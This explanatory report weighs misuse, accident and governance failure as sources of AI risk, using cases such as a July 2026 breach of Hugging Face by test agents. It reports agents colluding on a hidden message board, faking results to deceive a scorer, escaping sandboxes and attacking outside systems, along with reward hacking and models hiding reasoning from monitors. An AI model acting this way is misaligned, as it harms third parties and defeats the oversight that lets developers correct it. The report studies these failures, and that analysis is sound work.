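A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer that a novice would follow, so experts may gain more from AI than the trial's participants did. Anthropic says that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the threshold at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can no longer give that assurance about its current models, so as a precaution it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological questions, including many with legitimate medical uses. Anthropic has not shown that its models could help an expert make a weapon.

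Anthropic also published five cases of researchers who reached Claude through resellers or disguised connections and used it for work on dangerous viruses or toxins. They are working scientists, and the company does not claim that any intended harm. One was studying bird flu, and Anthropic's filters confined him or her to its weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this partly because the project aimed to weaken a virus.

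Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. But the cases do show that the filters often cannot distinguish research on a medicine from research on a weapon. Anthropic concludes that it will have to check who its users are as well as what they ask.

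### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Far more people use AI to steal from or humiliate someone than to kill. The World Internet Conference counts misuse and crime among the most pressing current risks. It cites an FBI warning that since April 2025 criminals have used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials and get access to accounts, information or money. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) of his colleagues deceived him on a video call.

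Most cases are much smaller, and AI adds to the harm mainly by increasing their number. Anthropic found an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. The studio would have needed about 340 hired writers to match that output if each wrote 500 messages a day. Claude almost never refused, because each conversation looked like ordinary role play and nothing in it revealed the deception.

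Sexual deepfakes are fake nude or sexual images of real people, and making one takes almost no skill. In 2023, schoolchildren in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photographs of more than 20 girls into fake nudes. Victims may lose no money, so any estimate of harm in dollars or deaths leaves out most of what they suffer.

All this is good evidence for the misuse view if "the larger risk" means the one that hurts people more often. It is weak evidence about catastrophes, because someone willing to run a dating scam may not be willing to release a virus.

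### What might hold attackers back

Very few people want to kill on a huge scale, and those who do may lack the practical skill. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories, trained scientists and the will to commit mass murder. As far as anyone knows, its attempts with biological agents killed nobody, and its best-known attack, the 1995 release of nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killed 13 people. The biology trial fits this history, since most of its participants failed with or without AI. A proponent of the misuse view could answer that a better adviser would help exactly this kind of group, which has the intent but lacks the know-how.

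A case from Yemen supports both sides. Anthropic found a group there that used Claude in place of software engineers to develop a guided rocket. The group test-fired one, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

These limits matter much less in hacking. Many people have a financial motive to hack, and hacking requires no laboratory, so an AI agent can do nearly all of the work. But hacking has done less damage than people fear from a pandemic. NotPetya, probably the costliest cyberattack on record, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017 by a White House estimate, a tenth of the usual threshold for a catastrophe. The evidence for the misuse view is therefore strongest for hacking and weakest for pandemics, even though the worst pandemic would probably be more severe than the worst cyberattack.

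AI also helps defenders, who have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, according to AISI. If a browser's makers find a flaw first, they can repair it for everyone, and OpenAI plans to extend Astra's advanced abilities to defenders after the first testers. But hospitals and small firms can take months to install a repair. Safeguards against attackers can also hinder defenders, and OpenAI has warned that Astra's may stop legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Attackers use AI to keep up with defenders too. In a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted, AI agents rebuilt the group's malicious software whenever security products began to detect it. Defence is harder still in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

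### Whether to believe the developers

Much of this evidence comes from companies with a stake in the answer. A warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is, and a focus on hostile users draws attention away from the company's own decisions. The National (2026) quotes one user of the social network X who complained that Anthropic keeps saying things "that cannot be verified". The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic withholds the conversations and the names of many victims.

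AI companies also have reasons not to exaggerate the danger of misuse. OpenAI's "Critical" rating came with delays and restrictions on a product it wanted to sell. Anthropic's report contains several embarrassing admissions, among them that Claude refused a request in a Chinese surveillance operation and then gave in when the user kept asking. A company that wanted only to advertise would probably have left that out.

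Outside evidence supports some of Anthropic's claims better than others. AISI's tests confirm that models have become much better at hacking, but not that attackers have used them as Anthropic describes. Microsoft's own July 2026 report on one of the Russian group's methods partly confirms the account of that operation. The biological cases have no outside confirmation because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents.

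## The accident view: unreliable systems are the larger danger

AI systems can also cause serious harm that nobody intends. Proponents of the accident view consider this the largest near-term danger, because developers cannot yet make their models reliably do what people want. A careful company would make fewer mistakes, but it would still be giving important work to systems whose behaviour it cannot guarantee.

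The more access and freedom people give these systems, the more damage they can do. A chatbot that misunderstands a question gives a bad answer, which the user may notice, but an agent with the same fault can delete files or break into a network before anyone checks. AI companies already rely on their models for much of their own work. Business Standard reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026.

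Even a rare fault matters at a large enough scale. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous, unauthorised action in 1 of every 100,000 tasks (an invented rate):

- 10,000 tasks a day ÷ 100,000 = one incident every ten days.
- 10 million tasks a day ÷ 100,000 = 100 incidents a day.

If a developer made the fault ten times rarer, the larger operation would still have ten incidents a day. Most might be trivial, so the danger depends largely on how bad the worst ones can be.

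### Malfunction, reward hacking and misalignment

In an ordinary malfunction, a system attempts the right task and does it badly. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had six days on site to study the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) admit in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the model made errors they did not catch for some time. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

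Reward hacking is scoring well in a way the developer did not intend. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, including cheating. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI describes asking an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a gap in the set-up that exposed the original, and copied it exactly. The copy earned a reward, so the model became more likely to cheat again. OpenAI has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but it finds it hard to separate hacks from legitimate shortcuts, because users sometimes want a clever shortcut.

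Misalignment is harder to demonstrate because nobody can observe a model's aims directly. Researchers infer them from what the model does and from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. During the July breach, some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tests, because the results would help other agents cheat. Several had concluded that their own scores were probably lost anyway. Others hesitated but went ahead after their peers pressured them.

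Pursuing a higher score does not fully explain this behavior. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks the habit spread to situations where nobody had asked for it. If so, the misalignment came from a trait OpenAI wanted and didn't require a hidden plan.

### The Hugging Face breach

In early July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use only that flaw to obtain a secret code, known as a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately in sandboxes without open access to the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

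Many of the tasks were probably impossible. By OpenAI's count, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and Wijk and colleagues give an estimate of 30 to 40 per cent. The main events followed quickly:

- **8 July:** An agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking other agents for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the same improvised message board.
- **9 July:** The agents could now work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check their records for cheating, so they began joint projects to deceive it.
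- **11 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, largely to look for clues about the scoring. Hundreds joined in.
- **12 July:** Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face shut out the agents that remained.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible.
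- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. It told the public the next day.

About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The research model powered roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

The attack was pointless even as a way of cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's scorer did not read the agents' records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

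According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused a customer's account at another company and an application that a third company hosted. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appear to relate to the test. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and call in outside specialists.

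### What the two investigations give as the cause

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own goals. Its figures support this. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

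OpenAI reviewed the training runs that produced the research model and found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common as training went on. Improper communication between agents had stayed about as frequent but had become more serious. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded some of this behaviour during training.

Wijk and colleagues also point to the impossible tasks, but they emphasise the number of agents and their cooperation more. So many agents were running at once, some of them for days, that the group could take on projects a single agent could not have managed. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents on the board during the main part of the attack joined it. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as out of bounds and unethical, but they expected it to be useful and tended to help their peers.

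OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to copy, whereas Wijk and colleagues think most of them were trying to learn how the scorer worked. In an AI-assisted review of 100 agents, about 60 per cent mainly targeted the scorer and about 30 per cent sought solutions or other agents' records. The difference affects the remedy, because a company can keep answers out of reach, but that would do little about agents that try to deceive whatever is evaluating them.

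Wijk and colleagues also disagree with OpenAI about whether the agents managed to falsify the records of their own actions. OpenAI found no attempt that affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked results that Wijk and colleagues found in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them. These fakes were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler ones.

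Neither report establishes the root cause. OpenAI examined the training itself, and outsiders have not confirmed its findings. The independent investigators agreed not to cover how the behaviour arose, whether the safeguards were adequate or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They also relied on one of the two models involved in the attack, and concede that it might have misled them. METR has said a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

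### Which safeguards failed

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an earlier run of ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating.

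| Kind of safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the agents | Agents recognised the limits and ignored them |
| Separation from the internet | Agents got out in May and again in July |
| Separation between agents | About 1,200 agents communicated and worked together |
| Monitoring and incident response | Early alerts did not lead to a lasting stop, and OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was under way |
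| Filters and automatic review of risky actions | OpenAI did not use its product safeguards in these tests |

OpenAI stresses that its product safeguards were missing. In preliminary experiments after the breach, the standard instructions and software around its public products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its defences against a failure it already knew about.

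The breach is an imperfect example for the accident view because warnings were missed, and a more careful company might have stopped the tests in June. The training results are better evidence, since OpenAI had not set out to reward cheating and discovered how widespread it was only when it searched past runs for it.

### Breaches by other developers' models

Anthropic and Meta have also reported models escaping from test environments (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, and one of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online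 identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two were by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Because several developers have had failures, one company's bad habits are less likely to be the cause. The companies could still share a management problem, since they compete in the same market and may be skipping the same precautions. The problem also extends beyond hacking tests, because the agent behind the Medicare breach had not been assigned to hack anything.

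### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Some people close to the developers think the next models will be harder to control. For the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates around the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, which had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in some tests. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

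Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought. The most worrying claim from Mills' sources is that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading version to satisfy the monitors. In July, by contrast, the agents wrote openly about how to deceive the scorer, and both investigations depended heavily on what they wrote. If the sources are right, investigators may find the next breach much harder to reconstruct.

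Outsiders cannot check this. The sources are anonymous, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* points out, and alarmed people may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Outsiders also cannot tell how often models hid their reasoning, or whether researchers had provoked them with deliberately difficult tests.

Other parts of the account have some support. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed in August that it had a "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work and which it did not plan to release. The company said the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than its previous big step. This confirms that staff use stronger models than the public can, but it does not show that those models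 are out of control.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes her main claim. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach supports that statement.

### Vulnerable chatbot users

Accidents in ordinary use are less dramatic but may affect many more people. Some users confide in a chatbot when they are lonely, delusional or suicidal. A model that agrees too readily can make things worse, although neither the user nor the company wants that.

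The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That acknowledgement supports the accident view, because OpenAI had trained the model to respond safely and the training did not always work.

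The number of people at risk is large. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

This figure measures distress, not harm caused by the chatbot. About one American adult in 20 seriously considers suicide in a given year, so many of these users would have been distressed anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them.

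Experiments have not settled the question. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, found that a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression. But that chatbot was specialised and used under clinical supervision, so the result is weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots. Chatbots may well have contributed to some deaths, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

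### How much ordinary safety engineering can do

None of the test breaches came close to a catastrophe. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, calls the fears about unreleased models a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. One of Hugging Face's own investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

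The damage stayed small largely because of what the agents happened to be looking for. They had enough access to do much more, and OpenAI discovered its part in the attack a week after it had ended. Schneier compares the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped its author's control in 1988 and disrupted thousands of computers. Its author had not meant to disrupt them, so the absence of malice is limited comfort. Still, for an accident to kill a million people or cost $100 billion, agents would probably need access to far more critical systems than Hugging Face's. One of the main uncertainties in the accident view is whether they will have that access by 2030.

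Critics can also point out that several breaches began with badly configured tests. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, switched off safeguards and let some of them run for days, which few customers would do. But the earliest warning at OpenAI came on 8 May, from an ordinary office task. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it could not open, so it tried to break into an internal system. Broken links and missing files are common at work. OpenAI also concedes that it trains at too large a scale to make sure every task has a proper solution.

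The broadest objection comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The organisations that deploy it will therefore have time to learn from small failures. Even without perfectly aligned models, they can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it, and install fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a badly misaligned system would ever gain much power. If it pursued its goals in absurd ways, it would fail at lesser jobs first, and nobody would trust it with greater ones.

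Much of the July evidence supports them. The agents exploited familiar weaknesses, such as shared credentials and too little separation between systems. A security engineer could have recommended most of OpenAI's remedies, such as narrower network access and several independent layers of defence, without knowing anything about alignment.

Other evidence counts against them. The agents discovered previously unknown software flaws, so any single barrier is less dependable against such agents than against an ordinary faulty program. The small failures from which developers are supposed to learn caution occurred in May and June, but OpenAI resumed testing anyway. Slow adoption by the rest of the economy did not help, because a developer uses its newest models long before its customers do.

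Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore most convincing for hospitals, power companies and other customers, which can wait for evidence before they connect an agent to anything dangerous. It is least convincing for the developers' own research systems, where Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI configured its tests and could only defend itself once the agents arrived.

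## Is governance failure a separate risk or a cause of the other two?

The Hugging Face breach supports both the governance view and the accident view. OpenAI's agents attacked the company though nobody had told them to, and OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. If both dangers can contribute to the same event, it may make little sense to ask which is larger.

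### Krueger's objection and the replies

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger objects to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. (X-risk is existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably permanent.) He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless somebody regulates them, as with any technology whose harms fall largely on outsiders. If that ends badly, he thinks calling it an accident would excuse the developers, because the word implies that nobody could have seen the harm coming. Calling it misuse would imply that someone wanted the harm, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks the typical culprit is somewhat selfish and accepts some risk to everyone in return for a large personal gain.

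Several people who replied on LessWrong, the forum where he posted this, did not read "accident" that way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the official inquiry into the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's safety paper, said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" is the word that sounds as if nobody did anything wrong.

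Rob Bensinger defended the distinction between misuse and accidents, which he said depends only on whether the developers intended the bad outcome. On his account, if someone tries to become a dictator with AI but cannot control the system, the outcome is an accident because his wishes no longer affect what happens. Bensinger also opposed using "recklessness" as the label. Researchers who don't feel reckless may conclude that the warning is about somebody else, and the word would draw attention to developers' psychology and away from the AI's properties.

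There are also practical reasons to keep the distinction. Byrnes finds that newcomers assume a warning about AI catastrophe must be about villains, even after he has told them many times that it is not. The remedies differ too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats intent as only one of seven dimensions of a risk, but recommends customer identity checks for intentional harm and better accountability and failure analysis for unintentional harm.

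Krueger granted that Shah had a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. He clarified that he mainly objects to treating accident and misuse as the only two options. Byrnes agreed with this objection and gave the example of a war in which both sides' AI systems do what their generals want and humanity dies in the crossfire.

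Much of this dispute is about the connotations of a word. What remains is that Bensinger asks whether anyone wanted the harm, while Krueger asks how much care people took if they didn't want it. Lawyers have a scale that covers both questions, which a commenter set out under an article on structural risk:

- **Intent:** the person wanted the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the harm was a known side effect.
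- **Recklessness:** the person knew there was a chance of harm.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known there was a chance.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

Bensinger uses "accident" for any unintended harm. But most examples of governance failure fall in the middle of the scale between pure accident and intent. Uber's engineers, who knew they had switched off the emergency brake, were probably reckless. A table that counts only accidents and misuse cannot show how many of the accidents involved recklessness.

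### Proximate and contributing causes

Misuse and accident describe a harm's proximate cause, the last event that brings it about. Governance failure is usually a contributing cause, an earlier condition that made the harm more likely. Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* why people overlook such conditions. We think of the switch as the cause of a light coming on because it is the last thing to move, although the light also needs wiring, power and a working bulb. A developer's internal checks, like the wiring, get little attention while they work.

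Causes can combine even when they occur years apart. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of someone who smokes at 18 to 20, works with asbestos at 45 to 65, and develops a lung cancer that needed both exposures. Similarly, a developer's training decision in spring can combine with a badly designed test in July.

This makes it hard to say what share of AI risk comes from governance failure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. If structure is only that, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much a particular risk would fall if developers had different incentives, and how that compares with the reduction from other remedies.

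Others treat governance failure as a separate category. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list organizational failure alongside misalignment, harmful human use and competitive deployment. They accept that these pathways interact but think each may need its own safeguards. The two positions are compatible, since a contributing cause can still be listed separately if it has its own remedy.

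### Why the shares add up to more than 100 per cent

Epidemiologists have a measure for Whittlestone's second question. The attributable fraction is the share of a risk that would disappear if somebody removed one cause and left everything else alone:

*attributable fraction* = (*risk now* − *risk without the cause*) / *risk now*

The risk without governance failure has to be the risk that would remain after an intervention removed that failure. The formula in *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* makes this explicit for disease. Comparing a badly run developer with a well-run one isn't enough, because the two may differ in other ways, such as how capable their models are.

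Suppose that each year there is a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophe through misuse and, independently, a 3 per cent chance of one through an accident. Good governance would lower these to 3 and 1 per cent. (All these figures are invented.)

- Risk now: 1 − (0.96 × 0.97) = 6.88%
- Risk with good governance: 1 − (0.97 × 0.99) = 3.97%

| What changes | Yearly risk left | Calculation | Attributable fraction |
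|---|---|---|---|
| No misuse | 3% | (6.88 − 3) / 6.88 | 56% |
| No accidents | 4% | (6.88 − 4) / 6.88 | 42% |
| Good governance | 3.97% | (6.88 − 3.97) / 6.88 | 42% |

The three shares add up to about 140 per cent because every catastrophe that good governance would prevent is also a case of misuse or an accident, so it counts twice. Misuse and accidents alone add up to about 98 per cent rather than 100 because both would happen in a few of the years, and preventing one would still leave the other. In this example, roughly two-thirds of the benefit of good governance comes from preventing accidents.

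The same thing happens in medicine. In an example from Rothman and Greenland, smokers who also drink get 12 cases of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year. The rate would be 3 if they didn't smoke and 4 if they didn't drink, so smoking accounts for 75 per cent of their cases and alcohol for 67 per cent. Some causes also work through others. The Canadian study *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* mentions smoking and inactivity, which cause heart disease partly through their effects on blood pressure and cholesterol. Governance failures cause harm through misuse and accidents in much the same way.

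Rothman and Greenland also describe a mistake that is easy to repeat with AI. In the 1970s, government scientists attributed as much as 40 per cent of cancer to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other factors left too little cancer to attribute to work. But one cancer can have several causes, so a large share for those factors doesn't rule out a large share for work. For the same reason, showing that misuse accounts for most of the risk doesn't by itself refute the governance view.

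### Which comparison to make

Misuse has the largest share in the example, but the comparison is uneven because it assumes every attacker is removed while developers are only improved. If better policing and faster vaccines could realistically lower the misuse risk from 4 to 3 per cent, the total would fall to 5.91 per cent. That is a 14 per cent reduction, a third of what good governance achieves.

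Another option is to force the shares to add up to 100 per cent. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this by giving weights to whole combinations of causes. Applied roughly to the example, and ignoring years with two catastrophes, the yearly risk divides into these parts:

- Misuse that good governance would not prevent: 3 points, or 43 per cent.
- Accidents that good governance would not prevent: 1 point, or 14 per cent.
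- Misuse and accidents that good governance would prevent: 3 points, or 43 per cent.

Misuse and governance now tie, although none of the underlying risks has changed. So people can't determine which is largest until they specify what they would remove, how completely they would remove it, and how they would count harms that have several causes.

The answer also depends on which cases someone compares. Rothman and Greenland give the example of chickens that develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will conclude that breed causes yellow legs, while a farmer who feeds different kinds of corn to one breed will conclude that diet does. Someone who compares one company's models will likewise notice that some are unreliable, but may miss a management problem that affects them all. If every frontier developer has the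 same weakness, comparing developers will not reveal it either.

### Three cases

The same approach applies to real events, though less exactly. For a single event, we can only ask whether it would still have happened without a given cause, because there is no percentage to calculate. Entries in italics are judgments, and the rest follows the published accounts.

| Case | Proximate cause | Contributing causes | Check that might have prevented the harm |
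|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Accident: agents attacked outside systems without instructions to do so | Tasks no model had solved; monitors and product safeguards not in use; missed warnings; *training that had rewarded cheating* | *Stopping the tests after the June alert; monitoring the agents' reasoning* |
| Medicare breach, June 2026 | Accident: an agent broke into a portal while researching medical spending | Missing safeguards of a public model; a flaw in the portal; *weak monitoring* | *Blocking further attempts once a site refused access; live monitoring* |
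| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Misuse: a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state directed Claude | Claude accepted a false story about security testing; *weak defences at the organisations breached* | *Checking who was asking for hacking work; earlier detection* |

The Hugging Face breach has the best evidence of a governance failure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. But the company already ran such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents before July, so the precaution was known and practical. It did not run them on these tests.

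Other causes had little to do with OpenAI's management. The agents used 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face passwords or keys and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. The attack might have failed without them, but that does not make Hugging Face or its users responsible for what OpenAI's agents did.

The outside investigation does little to confirm OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so most of what is known about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI itself. The company had reason to play them down, which makes its admission that it missed them fairly credible, but there may have been other warnings.

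In the Medicare case, the lack of a legal reporting deadline contributed to the delay in telling the victim, but it was not a cause of the breach.

The espionage campaign is the weakest case for the governance view. A stricter check might have stopped the group from using Claude, but the group could have used another model or its own hackers, perhaps working more slowly or against fewer targets. Calling Anthropic's part a governance failure would also require evidence that it ignored a warning or skipped a precaution a careful developer would have taken.

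### Hindsight

Once a harm has happened, it is easy to find a governance failure behind it. Rothman and Greenland illustrate the problem with such broad categories using a much-publicised 1960 estimate that attributed up to 90 per cent of cancer to the environment. They point out that if "environment" means everything except genes, its true share is 100 per cent for every disease, since no disease develops without some outside conditions. Similarly, if "governance failure" means anything a developer could have done differently, its share of harms is also 100 per cent, which is useless for setting priorities.

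Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others learned that the city had skipped the precaution and a flood had followed, and most found the city negligent.

A formula that the US judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 shows why this matters. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that stopping a test would cost $200,000 and that a break-in would do $20 million of damage:

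- If staff reasonably put the chance of a break-in at 0.5 per cent, the expected damage is $100,000, and carrying on is defensible.
- If a reviewer who knows about the break-in puts the chance at 5 per cent, the expected damage is $1 million, and carrying on looks negligent.

The staff who let OpenAI's tests continue after the alert on 27 June may have made a decision of this kind. A fair judgement of them depends on how many similar alerts they received and how many were harmless. It also depends on what they had been told, since another team had already seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet.

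OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by Axios, says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its announcement the same day says "should have". "Could" is a claim about what would have stopped the breach, while "should" comes close to admitting fault. Both sentences mention the benefit of hindsight.

Evidence from before the harm is the best protection against hindsight bias. A written warning, a promise the company broke, or a precaution it already used elsewhere shows what people could reasonably have known or done. The Hugging Face breach meets this standard because one team had seen the forbidden behaviour in May and the monitors already existed. The previously unknown software flaws do not meet it, since OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and the agents still found a way out. The evidence is weaker for the Medicare breach. The May warning came first,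 but it concerned agents escaping a closed test, and inferring a risk to an Australian health portal from that would have taken some imagination.

A list of harms can exaggerate the developer's fault in each case and still miss most careless decisions, because a company that skips its tests and gets lucky leaves no incident to analyse.

### Governance failures without an attacker or a malfunction

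Some governance failures would be neither misuse nor accidents, even if we knew everything about them. The clearest example is abuse by a developer's own leaders, such as the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear. The system would do exactly what its makers wanted, and no outsider would have attacked anything, though some analysts would still call this misuse.

A company can also sell a product that works as designed while knowing that it hurts people. For example, a developer might build a companion chatbot to maximise the time lonely users spend with it, even though the developer's own research has shown that heavy use makes them lonelier. The users are not misusing the chatbot, and the software is not faulty. Critch and Russell would call this willful indifference.

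Harms that come from competition as a whole are harder to classify. Whittlestone describes competent, well-meaning organisations that gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a military example, in which AI makes it easier to find an enemy's nuclear missiles. Each side may then feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI system directly. These dangers could reasonably form their own category, but they are mostly not developer governance failures, because a single company could behave impeccably and leave them almost unchanged. The remedy has to come from governments or agreements between rivals.

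How much risk governance creates by itself could settle the ranking. Suppose that, in the worked example, leaders' abuse and similar failures add a separate 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and that good governance would remove all of it:

- Risk now: 1 − (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99) = 7.81%
- Risk with good governance: 3.97%, as before
- Share attributable to governance: (7.81 − 3.97) / 7.81 = 49%

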